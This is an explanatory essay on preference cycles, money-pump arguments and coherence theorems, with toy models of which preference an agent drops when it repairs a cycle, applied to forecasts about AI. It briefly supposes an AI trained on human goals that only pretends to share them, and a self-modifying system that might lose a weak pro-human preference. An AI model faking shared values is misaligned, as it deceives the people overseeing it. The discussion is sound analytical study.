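# Which preference gives way when a preference cycle is broken

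## Preference cycles, money pumps and the question of what changes

A preference cycle is a set of strict preferences that forms a loop, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires should bear on its choices, such loops are mostly considered a fault. The usual argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it began with less money. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and since at least 2008 writers on artificial intelligence have used the argument to predict that capable machines will rid themselves of cycles. A machine that did so would have to change at least one preference in the loop, but the argument does not determine which one.

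### Preferences that loop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the standard definitions of strict preference and indifference, which are both based on weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it finds A at least as preferable as B. It strictly prefers A to B when it weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A. It is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other.

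Someone offered an apple or an orange may also be unable to compare them, so that neither counts as at least as preferable as the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap. Adding a penny to the apple would make an indifferent person prefer it, but someone with a preferential gap may still be unable to compare the two options.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as preferable as B and B is at least as preferable as C, A is also at least as preferable as C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle, which breaks this rule because the first two preferences require it to rank A above C. Preferences can also be intransitive without forming a cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each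 pair, yet prefers three lumps to one. Only one of these three comparisons is a strict preference, so they do not form a cycle of strict preferences. Each pairwise preference in a cycle, such as A over B, is a link.

Preferences that are each sensible on their own can form a cycle, so a cycle need not come from carelessness. The earliest money-pump example in print is in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In the example, a Mr. S. is choosing among three academic jobs, and the higher the rank, the lower the salary. Job a would make him a full professor on $5,000, job b an associate professor on $5,500, and job c an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers a to b and b to c because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers c to a because the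 larger difference in salary between them outweighs the difference in rank.

A preference cycle can also arise more mechanically, from combining several criteria. Suppose an agent scores options on three criteria and prefers whichever of two options does better on at least two of them. If the first criterion ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although no single criterion contains a cycle.

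### One lap of the pump

Suppose an agent with this cycle holds C and has some coins. A trader offers B in exchange for C and one coin. The agent prefers B to C, so it pays. The trader then offers A for B and one coin, and the agent pays again because it prefers A to B. Finally, the trader offers C for A and one coin. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays a third time. It is back to holding C, with three fewer coins. Its preferences would lead it to accept the same three trades again.

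In the 1955 example, the department head offers Mr. S. the same trades, from c to b and then from b to a, charging $25 for each. Just as Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back and offers him c.

The lap works only if the agent cares enough about each swap to pay a coin for it. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The strength of a link is the most the agent would pay to swap the less preferred option for the preferred one. In the example, all three links have a strength of more than one coin. If the link C over A had a strength of only half a coin, the agent would decline the third trade and keep A, even though it would still prefer C to A.

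An agent that foresees the whole scheme may also refuse to complete it. Suppose it knows that there will be three offers and that one refusal ends the trading. Reasoning backwards, it sees that if it held A, it would pay for C. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with C and three coins poorer, while refusing would leave it with B and only one coin poorer. Since it prefers B to C, it would refuse. It would still accept the first trade, because it is willing to pay one coin for B. Gustafsson concedes that this kind of foresight defeats the standard money pump.

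It does not defeat every version. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a trap in 2020 that turns the agent's foresight against it. In the labels used here, the agent again holds C and knows that up to three offers will come:

1. Pay one coin, keep C, and the trader leaves.
2. If the agent refuses that, swap C for A at no charge.
3. If it refuses that too, swap C for B at no charge.

At the last offer, the agent would take B, which it prefers to C. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between A and B, and the agent would take A. The first offer is then effectively a choice between C less a coin and A. The agent prefers C to A by more than a coin, so it pays, even though it could have kept both C and the coin by refusing every offer.

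Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, reaches a similar result without backward reasoning. In his example, Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among the flavours form a cycle. Because she has a pint of everything, each of three swaps improves her holdings by her own standards, whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she ends up with the same three pints and less money. The argument works only if her preference for one flavour over another stays the same however much of each she has, and Dougherty admits that it fails against someone whose preferences form a cycle only over single pints.

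### An argument about rationality and a forecast about machines

Philosophers draw the normative conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, for human beings or for anything else that has preferences. Gustafsson does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones tend to do harm. He also considers it irrelevant whether an agent is likely to meet a trader like the one above, since an agent's rationality should not depend on the luck of its circumstances.

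Even this limited conclusion has opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument, associated with Larry Temkin, that different features may properly matter in different comparisons, such as speed for one pair of cars, safety for another and beauty for a third. If so, we have no reason to expect the three verdicts to form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

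The forecast about AI is a separate claim and needs its own support. It is usually stated in terms of utility. A utility function gives every option a number so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. No utility function fits a cycle, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive, have no gaps and meet two further conditions, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

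People who write about AI often call this a coherence theorem, a label for results that connect conditions such as transitivity with a utility function or with avoiding sure losses. People disagree about whether any theorem proves the connection with avoiding sure losses.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference address, gives the classic form of the forecast. Its example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take money from agents that have them. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality, but only where a competitor is already exploiting the weakness. Omohundro argues that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would go further, because it would consider every possible vulnerability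 and want to remove them all, provided that this did not take too many resources.

That proviso matters more than its place in a ten-minute talk suggests. A cycle might never be worth repairing if the machine seldom meets the options in it, or if each time around costs only a trivial sum. Anyone making a prediction has to take this into account, but Gustafsson can ignore it because any avoidable payment, however small, is enough for his purpose.

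There are further gaps between the two claims. Riley Harris's summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* lists three assumptions the argument needs in order to tell us how future systems will behave: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected utility. Bales rejects all three. The third is the most relevant here, because even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, a forecaster would still need to know each system's utility function.

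### Which of the three has changed?

The agent in the example might stop paying but keep its cycle, either because the price exceeded the strength of one of its preferences or because it saw the scheme coming. But if it has really given up the cycle, which of its three preferences has changed?

Three options form three pairs, and a strict preference in each pair allows eight patterns. Six are rankings, which Davidson and colleagues list using timocracy, oligarchy and democracy as the options. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. Reversing any single link of a cycle produces a ranking, but a different one for each link, so the resulting ranking depends on which preference changes.

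| Link the agent reverses | Ranking it ends up with, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

All three results are transitive, and a utility function fits each of them equally well, but they differ in which options rank best and worst. In every row, the option that the reversed link used to favour drops to the bottom of the ranking, and the option it used to disfavour rises to the top. Reversing a link is therefore a small edit to the list of preferences that greatly changes what the agent will pursue.

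A milder change would be for the agent to replace one strict preference with indifference, but this may not be enough. If it becomes indifferent between C and A but is willing to swap options it regards as equal, it will still pay a coin to trade C for B, pay another to trade B for A, and then accept C for nothing. Each lap now costs it two coins instead of three. An agent that declines to trade between equals would escape this pump, although its preferences would remain intransitive.

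An attempt to repair a preference cycle can leave another cycle in its place. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. Noticing that it treats oranges inconsistently, the entity lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges and is indifferent between oranges and pears, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but says she does not know. Her broader point is that pressure towards coherence does not determine exactly where a system will end up.

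The money-pump literature offers little help with those details because it deliberately holds preferences fixed. Dougherty says he is considering agents who stably keep their intransitive preferences. Gustafsson stipulates that his agents do not revise theirs while the offers are being made. He has a good reply to anyone who objects, which is that if an agent has to give up its cycle to escape the pump, the argument has succeeded. A theory of rationality needs nothing more. Davidson and colleagues do mention revision, saying they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about a and c after his first two choices. But they raise it as a difficulty in inferring preferences from choices made at different times, and they do not ask why that ranking would change rather than one of the others.

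The question bears on whether an AI trained on human data would keep a slight concern for humans. Such a system might acquire a weak pro-human preference, meaning that it would give up only a little for human survival or welfare, though researchers disagree about how likely this is. Grace argues that a system trained to have human-like goals could end up with values very close to ours, as long as training does not produce one that only pretends to share them. Her argument is about how far off the values are when training ends. If the pro-human preference were part of a cycle that the system later repaired, whether it survived would depend on which preference the system reversed. If the system reversed the pro-human one, the option kindest to humans could go from winning one of its two comparisons to losing both.

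## What coherence theorems leave undecided

Preferences that fail any of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fit no expected utility function. The theorem concerns only the preferences an agent has at one time. An agent with a cycle fails the conditions, and an agent that has repaired its cycle may meet them, but the theorem contains no steps leading from one to the other. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, although it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them. These theorems limit which preferences an agent can have after a repair, and with three options the remaining possibilities are easy to count.

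### Thirteen orderings of three options

Three of the six strict rankings of three options reverse one link of the cycle, and the other three (A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A) reverse two. An agent that wanted to disturb its preferences as little as possible would choose a ranking that reverses only one, but nothing in the theorems favours small changes.

Allowing ties adds seven orderings. Two options tie in six of them, either above or below the third, and all three tie in the last. A tie removes a link in the cycle, because the agent no longer prefers either option to the other.

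| Ordering | How many | Links kept | Links suspended | Links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, one reversal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict, two reversals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two options tied | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three tied | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can reach a complete, transitive ordering only by reversing at least one of these preferences or becoming indifferent among all three options. If it keeps A over B and B over C, transitivity requires it to prefer A to C, which reverses its preference for C over A. The same reversal is required if it becomes indifferent between A and B but keeps B over C. So the agent cannot reach a utility function by replacing one preference with indifference and leaving the other two unchanged.

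An agent can also leave the cycle without reaching any of the thirteen orderings. Each of the three pairs can go either way or tie, which makes 27 patterns. Thirteen of these are the orderings, two are the cycles, and the other twelve contain no cycle of strict preferences but still fit no utility function.

### Refusing, suspending and reversing

An agent that holds A and will not pay to swap it for C may have stopped trading for several reasons. It may still prefer C but refuse to act on that preference. It may have suspended the preference, which leaves either a tie or a preferential gap. Or it may have reversed the preference and now prefer A. A trader who sees only the refusal cannot tell which happened.

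A free choice between A and C, with no further trades to follow, would reveal more. An agent that was only refusing to trade would take C, while one that had reversed its preference would take A. An agent with a tie or a gap might take either, and adding a penny to one option would help distinguish a tie from a gap.

Refusing to trade can be a lasting response to a money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, recalls two standard escapes for Mr. S., the academic with cyclic preferences over jobs. He might catch on after two trades and stop trading with the department head, or resolve in advance to avoid any trades that would end in his exploitation. Gustafsson had argued in 2013 that such escapes are irrelevant because the trader is only a dramatic device. If Mr. S. had to choose once from all three jobs, he would prefer another job to whichever one he took.

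Levy replies that this assumes preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three. In an example he takes from Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to visiting Rome. He prefers mountaineering to staying home because staying home would seem cowardly. Given all three options, he can happily choose Rome, which would make him seem cultured. Mr. S. could likewise make a fresh choice among his three options, or pick one at random, and still have cyclic pairwise preferences.

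Maurice's preferences arguably don't form a cycle. Staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering may be a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Broome warns against redescribing options this way in every case, because if every apparent cycle could be explained away, nobody could ever break the rule against cycles. Where the redescription is legitimate, there is no cycle, so no preference has to give way.

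An agent that only refuses to act on one preference in the cycle still has all three, and it may act on that one as soon as its circumstances change. Replacing that preference with indifference breaks the cycle of strict preferences, but preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C is still intransitive.

Gustafsson extends the money pump to acyclic cases like this one, assuming the agent has no preferential gaps. The extension relies on a small payment to break a tie. Suppose the agent has paid its usual two coins to get from C to A. The trader now offers it half a coin to take C in exchange for A. The agent accepts, because it prefers C with half a coin to A alone, and ends up back at C with one and a half coins fewer. Refusing to trade between equals doesn't protect the agent, because the half coin makes the last trade unequal.

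A preferential gap is harder to exploit because an extra half a coin may not settle the choice. Gaps also let an agent make its strict preferences transitive without reversing any of them. It can keep preferring A to B and have no preference in the other two pairs, but then no utility function fits its preferences.

A gap in an agent's preferences may also be temporary. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) considers an agent that prefers B to C and C to A (in the labels used here) but has no attitude about how A compares with B. If the agent fills such gaps by a fixed rule, and the rule is to prefer A to B, it acquires a cycle.

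### Requirements that forbid a combination

Philosophers who study rationality say that a requirement has wide scope if it forbids a combination of attitudes but leaves open which of them to drop. Broome takes ordinary requirements of rationality to have wide scope. One example, from the opening of his *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), is the requirement not to have contradictory intentions, which someone can meet by dropping either intention.

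Dietrich and colleagues formally define a requirement as the set of all states of mind that satisfy it. The requirement against a cycle rules out having all three links together. An agent can have any of eight combinations of the links, from none to all three, and seven satisfy the requirement.

Gilbert Harman drew a similar distinction for beliefs, between what they logically imply and how a person should revise them. Suppose someone believes that today is Monday, that the library opens on Mondays and that the library is shut. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. Logic does not determine whether the person is wrong about the day, the opening hours or the library being shut.

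The formal theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s, fills this gap with extra information. One version adds an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up. When beliefs conflict, the person gives up the less entrenched ones first. If our library visitor is surer of the date and the shut door than of the opening hours, the visitor gives up the belief about the opening hours.

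Coherence alone doesn't determine which preference in a cycle should give way, just as it doesn't determine which of several conflicting beliefs to give up. Rules for choosing a preference to drop are meant to provide what is missing. The comparison with beliefs is imperfect, because when three beliefs conflict, at least one is false and the person can try to find out which, but there may be no fact that shows one preference in a cycle to be mistaken.

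*Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers an agent who accepts transitivity, discovers that the preferences he expresses are intransitive, and believes that some options really are better than others. On this account, it is reasonable to demand that any changes he makes to his preferences reflect his beliefs about what is better. That demand comes from those beliefs, so someone without them could not use it to decide which preference to change.

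In *Why be rational?*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2005) denies that all rational requirements have wide scope, that is, that they all leave open which attitude to change. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to see a doctor but does not intend to go. Under a wide-scope requirement, she can comply either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. These do not seem equally good responses, because her belief gives her grounds for going, whereas her lack of intention gives her no grounds for thinking that she need not go. A narrow-scope requirement would reflect this difference by requiring her to intend to go if she believes that she ought to.

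Much of the wide-scope view's appeal is that it avoids bootstrapping, a problem that narrow scope creates. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates the problem with a person who wants to poison a wealthy aunt. If anyone who wants to poison the aunt ought to use cyanide, then this person ought to give her cyanide, which is plainly false. Broome applies the "ought" to the whole conditional, so that the person can comply by giving up the wish. Kolodny accepts that some requirements have narrow scope and instead concludes from bootstrapping that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general.

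Defenders of wide scope accept the asymmetry but deny that it counts against their view. They reply that a requirement can forbid a combination even if, for separate reasons, one way out of it is more sensible than another. In *State or process requirements?*, Kolodny (2007) conjectures that the choice between wide and narrow scope has seemed important because people were implicitly thinking about process requirements, which govern how a person moves from one state of mind to the next. He maintains that some process requirements have narrow scope.

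Even if Kolodny is right about the doctor, his point does not carry over easily to a cycle. A belief about what one ought to do clearly comes before the intention, but the links of a cycle all stand in the same relation to one another. A narrow-scope rule might forbid preferring C to A if you prefer A to B and B to C. But equally good rules forbid preferring A to B if you prefer B to C and C to A, and preferring B to C if you prefer C to A and A to B. An agent with the whole cycle falls under all three rules and would have to drop every link. Singling out one link would require adopting one rule and rejecting the other two, and transitivity provides no reason to do that.

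Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, reports Broome's thesis that replacing a wide-scope requirement with the corresponding narrow-scope one makes no difference to whether somebody is fully rational. So the dispute over scope can only affect how a person who is not yet rational ought to proceed.

Dietrich and colleagues ask whether a person with cyclic preferences could remove the cycle by reasoning. They follow Broome in treating reasoning as a conscious process in which existing attitudes give rise to a new one. Reasoning of this kind only adds attitudes, but breaking a cycle requires losing at least one of its preferences. They use this to prove that no set of such reasoning rules can be relied on to remove cycles.

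In their model, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A infers from the first two preferences that it prefers A to C. But it still prefers C to A. If it continues in this way, it ends up preferring each option to the other in every pair. Its preferences are then transitive but contradict each other.

Something other than reasoning therefore has to remove a link, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways this might happen. Reasoning may destroy the grounds for an attitude, which then fades by itself. An attitude that needs refreshing may expire because the agent has formed another that conflicts with it. Or a conscious attitude may displace an unconscious one. In each case, which link goes depends on the agent's psychology, for example on which preference had weak grounds or had not come to mind lately. The result is specific to Broome's conception of reasoning. A program that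 can overwrite its stored values can delete a link directly, but the program or its designers still need some way to choose which one.

### When a sensible correction fails

An agent that has chosen which preference in a cycle to change can still fail to repair the cycle. The entity in Grace's fruit example preferred oranges to pears directly, but the rest of its loop (pears over apples, apples over bananas, bananas equal to oranges) put pears above oranges. Lowering oranges to the level of pears doesn't fix this, though it looks like a fair compromise. It only moves the tie from bananas and oranges to oranges and pears, which is why Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones.

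Suppose the entity in her example keeps correcting its preferences in the same way. It lowers pears to the level of apples, then apples to the level of bananas, then bananas to the level of oranges. Each correction moves the tie one place, and after the fourth, the entity has the same preferences it started with.

The entity could have reached a proper ordering by making a bolder change to the pair it first noticed. If it had put pears above oranges and left bananas and oranges equal, pears would have come first, apples next, and bananas and oranges tied for last. Putting apples above pears would also have produced a proper ordering, but with pears last. The final ordering again depends on which preference changes, and the entity reaches neither of these orderings by compromising on whichever pair it notices.

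Grace's guess that such failures are rarer than successful repairs is plausible for an agent that considers all its preferences together, but less obviously right for one that fixes conflicts pair by pair as they come up. She also points out that pressure towards coherence has finite strength, so how quickly it changes a given system is an empirical question. Even if a system will eventually become coherent, its preferences could stay intransitive for as long as anyone cares about.

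### The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems, at least in the sense used by people writing about AI. The usual case for expecting advanced AI to maximise expected utility appeals to theorems said to show that any agent that does not is liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found none that shows this.

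Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's refers to domination or exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation, since they describe sets of bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns domination, although it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify those assumptions, but Thornley objects that these arguments are not theorems because they depend on further premises that may be false.

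Thornley mainly disputes the premise that agents with preferential gaps will be money-pumped. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it had at the start. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent will then refuse A− and keep B. He argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

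One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. It uses the amount an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, which is negative if the agent would have to receive money. If these amounts never add up to a positive total over a round trip, then an agent that would pay to move from C to B and from B to A will not move from A to C for free. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it rules out only cycles, and maximising expected utility requires much more than their absence. The critic grants that no theorem meets Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem but considers the definition odd, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the term.

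The theorem for preference cycles requires the prices around a cycle to sum to zero, but it does not determine which preference must change. Suppose an agent would pay three coins to trade B for A, two to trade C for B, and one to trade A for C. Trading once around the cycle costs it six coins. The agent can satisfy the theorem by changing the last price to minus five, changing the first to minus three, or lowering each price by two. As the critic notes, the theorem also assumes that prices stay fixed over time, so it does not cover an agent that is still changing them.

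Another critic proposed handling preference gaps by having the trader swap the two options in whichever direction helped the money pump, arguing that an agent with no preference would not object. But Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason to object. The gap itself is another reason, since an agent that cannot compare two options need not be willing to exchange them.

A harder case for Thornley is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. These are the preferences that remain when an agent suspends one link of a cycle. Given a choice between A and C, the agent may take C, then pay a penny to trade it for B and another to trade B for A, when it could have had A for nothing. Thornley replies that an agent that foresaw these offers would take A at once, because choosing C would lead to A minus two pence. His critic points out that such an agent would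 even pay a penny for A at the start to avoid the later offers. Thornley agrees that this is weird and is inclined to call it irrational, but he denies that the agent has followed a dominated strategy.

He also conceded, more importantly for forecasting, that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know in advance what trades they would face. Without that knowledge, the money pump seems to work. An agent that suspends one preference in the cycle, leaving a gap between the two options, is therefore much safer if it knows what offers it will get.

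Thornley's policy also raises the question of whether an agent that adopts it has really kept its preferences. A critic asked how resolving always to choose B over A− differs from coming to prefer B to A−. Thornley answered that this depends on what a preference is. If preferring B to A− just means reliably choosing it over A−, there is no difference. But a preference might also involve taking opportunities to shift probability from A− to B when choosing between lotteries, and an agent could follow the policy without doing that. The critic suspected that such an agent would be open to money pumps built out of lotteries.

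The same question arises for an agent that always refuses to swap A for C. If preferences are only patterns of choice, a reliable enough refusal is a change of preference, and there is no sharp line between refusing to act on a preference and suspending or reversing it. On the more demanding definition, one could test whether the preference for C over A had survived by offering the agent a gamble between the two and seeing whether it would raise the chance of C. Anyone who predicts that a preference will survive needs to specify which definition they are using, because an agent might never again choose C over A directly and still favour C in every gamble.

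Thornley thinks it also matters when the changes happen. A money pump might push an agent to fill all the gaps in its preferences in advance, or to settle each one only if it meets a series of offers that would exploit it, as it does under his policy. One critic observed that after enough choices such an agent would appear from the outside to have complete preferences, shaped by whichever options it had considered first. An agent that has turned down A will afterwards refuse to trade B for A−, while another agent with the same preferences that has never had the chance to choose A may accept.

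## How the order of offers selects the link

Two agents with the same strict preference cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, might settle on different rankings if they meet the same offers in different orders. Whether they do depends on their repair rule, the procedure an agent uses to choose which link to change. Two simple repair rules, constructed as illustrations rather than taken from the literature, show how order can matter. The second closely resembles a published model of committee voting.

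### Model 1: an agent with a loss limit

The blog post *Money pumping* points out that a trader can keep leading an agent round a cycle until the agent runs out of cash or its preferences change. Model 1 specifies one way the preferences can change.

Suppose the agent starts with C and pays a fee f for every trade. It keeps a running total of its losses and has a limit, L. When a trade would take the total above L, the agent refuses the trade and reverses the link behind it. Every link is strong enough to be worth the fee, so only the limit can make the agent refuse a trade for something it prefers.

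The agent can afford floor(L/f) trades, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, so it refuses trade number floor(L/f) + 1. If the k links of the cycle are numbered from 0 in the order in which the agent meets them, this refusal breaks link number floor(L/f) mod k, the remainder after dividing floor(L/f) by k.

An agent that starts with C meets the links in the order B over C (number 0), A over B (number 1) and C over A (number 2). Suppose the fee is one coin per trade and the limit is ten coins. The agent accepts ten trades, which take it round the cycle three times and then to B. The eleventh offer is A in exchange for B and a coin. The agent refuses, although it accepted the same offer as its second, fifth and eighth trades. The remainder when 10 is divided by 3 is 1, so the agent gives up link number 1, A over B.

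| Starts with | Limit (L) | Holds when it stops | Link it reverses | Ranking it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | B | A over B | B, C, A |
| C | 11 | A | C over A | A, B, C |
| C | 12 | C | B over C | C, A, B |
| B | 10 | A | C over A | A, B, C |

Raising the limit from ten coins to eleven moves A from the bottom of the ranking to the top, as does starting from B instead of C. In every row, the option the agent holds when it stops ends up ranked first. This is because the agent prefers only one other option to the one it holds, and it breaks the cycle by reversing that preference.

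The trader can control the order of offers only by choosing where on the loop to begin, because an agent holding C will pay only for B, one holding B only for A, and one holding A only for C. But the trader can also change the price. At 0.9 coins a trade, the agent with a limit of ten coins can afford eleven trades, and it gives up its preference for C over A. At 0.8 coins it can afford twelve, and it gives up its preference for B over C. A trader that knew the limit could therefore choose which preference the agent lost.

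The order of offers and the limit L together fully determine which link gives way. But for a forecaster who doesn't know L and considers every whole number from 0 to 98 equally likely, each link has a probability of exactly one third of giving way.

The order of offers is a better guide to which link gives way when the agent loses patience quickly. Suppose the agent has a constant chance of refusing each trade instead of a fixed limit. If that chance is one half, it gives up the first link it meets with probability 4/7, the second with probability 2/7 and the third with probability 1/7. If the chance is one in a hundred, the probabilities are 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%, so knowing where the trading began barely helps predict which link it gives up.

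In Model 1, the strength of a link doesn't affect whether it gives way, as long as it exceeds the fee. An agent that would pay a thousand coins to swap B for A, and only two for either of the other swaps, still gives up its preference for A over B if its limit is ten. This is implausible for an agent that thinks carefully about its preferences, but more plausible for a cruder one that assumes its latest trade must be the mistake.

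### Model 2: an agent that stands by its answers

In Model 2, a questioner shows the agent pairs of options, one pair at a time, and asks which it prefers. The agent stands by every answer it gives. If its earlier answers settle a new pair, it gives the answer that follows from them, so it refuses any link that would close a cycle. Otherwise, it answers according to its original preferences.

Suppose the questioner asks about B and C, then A and B, then A and C. The agent answers B and then A, which commits it to ranking A above C. At the last question it chooses A, giving up its original preference for C over A, and its ranking is A, B, C. If the question about A and B had come last, it would have given up its preference for A over B instead.

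In any single cycle, the link offered last is dropped, because the other links contradict it only once they are all in place. If the order is random, each link in a cycle of k links is equally likely to come last, so each is dropped with probability 1/k.

The two models can give different results for the same sequence of offers. A Model 2 agent that starts with C and is taken round the pump pays for B, pays for A and then refuses to buy C back. It always keeps the first link it meets and loses the preference for C over A. A Model 1 agent does the same if its limit is two coins, but with a limit of twelve it loses the preference for B over C, the first link it meets. Predicting which link will go therefore requires knowing the repair rule as well as the order of offers.

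In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a committee that works much like the Model 2 agent. The committee ranks a set of alternatives by voting on pairs, and its chair, who has no vote, chooses which pair comes next. Each vote also settles any pair whose order follows by transitivity from the votes so far, and the committee never votes on a settled pair. Curello and Sinander require this because otherwise the final ranking might place an alternative below one that it had beaten in a vote.

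In their first example, a three-way cycle, the chair can reach three different rankings by choosing which pairs to put to a vote. They also point out that the committee could be a single leader with inconsistent judgements and the chair his crafty adviser, and they suggest Henry VIII and Cardinal Wolsey as an example.

Some rankings can't result from any order of offers. In the final ranking, the committee must have preferred each alternative to the one directly below it, because transitivity can settle a pair only through an alternative ranked between them. An agent with our cycle can't end up with A, C, B, because that puts A directly above C and the agent prefers C to A. The other two rankings that reverse two links are impossible for the same reason. Model 2 therefore always reverses only one link, the fewest needed to turn a three-link cycle into a strict ranking, and the order of offers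 determines which one.

An adviser can exploit this without knowing the leader's preferences. Curello and Sinander recommend a strategy in which a committee chair first calls a vote on her two least favourite alternatives. She then takes her next least favourite and pits it against those already ranked, from the top down, until it wins or reaches the bottom. She repeats this with each remaining alternative, ending with her favourite. Curello and Sinander prove that, whatever the committee's preferences, no other ranking she could have reached is unambiguously closer to her own preferences.

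Suppose an adviser wants the ranking A, B, C and the leader has our cycle. The adviser asks the leader to choose between B and C, then between A and B. The leader chooses B and then A, which produces the ranking the adviser wanted, even though the leader prefers C to A. If the adviser had asked about A and C second, the leader would have chosen C, and A would have finished last.

### How many preferences go

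With more options, the order can also change how many preferences the agent loses. Suppose an agent is choosing among W, X, Y and Z and prefers the earlier letter in every pair except W and Z, where it prefers Z. These preferences come from another of Curello and Sinander's examples, with the alternatives renamed.

If the questioner asks about W and X, then X and Y, then Y and Z, the agent commits itself to the ranking W, X, Y, Z. It loses only its preference for Z over W, the one most people would call the odd one out. If the questioner instead asks about Y and Z, then Z and W, then W and X, the agent chooses Y, Z and W, which commits it to the ranking Y, Z, W, X. It then keeps its preference for Z over W but loses its preferences for W over Y, X over Y and X over Z.

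If all six pairs come up in random order, the agent loses one preference in about 48% of orders, two in about 46% and three in about 6%. In the orders where it loses three, Y comes first, even though Y was third of four in the ranking that fitted all but one of the agent's original preferences.

A preference may also belong to several cycles. Suppose the agent prefers A to B but ranks each of m further options below B and above A. Each further option forms a three-link cycle with A and B, and all m cycles share the link A over B. Assume that the cycles are otherwise separate and that nobody asks the agent to compare the further options with one another.

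To find the chance that a Model 2 agent gives up the shared link, imagine that each question arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Suppose the question about A and B arrives at time t. One particular cycle will contradict the link if both of its other links have already come up, which has probability t². The chance that none of the m cycles contradicts it is therefore (1 − t²)^m. Averaging over all the times at which the question might arrive gives

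P(the agent gives up the shared link) = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − t²)^m dt.

With one cycle, the integral is 1 − 1/3, so the probability is 1/3, as before. With two cycles, the integral is 1 − 2/3 + 1/5, or 8/15, and the probability rises to 7/15. It doesn't double to 2/3 because both cycles are likely to contradict the shared link if it comes up late, and probably neither will if it comes up early. With ten cycles, the probability is about 0.73.

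When m cycles share a link, an agent that refuses the shared link breaks every cycle and loses only that preference. If it accepts the shared link, it must later give up one other link in each cycle, so it loses m preferences.

| Cycles sharing the link | Chance the agent gives up the shared link | Chance it gives up any particular other link | Average number of links it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
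| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 3.43 |

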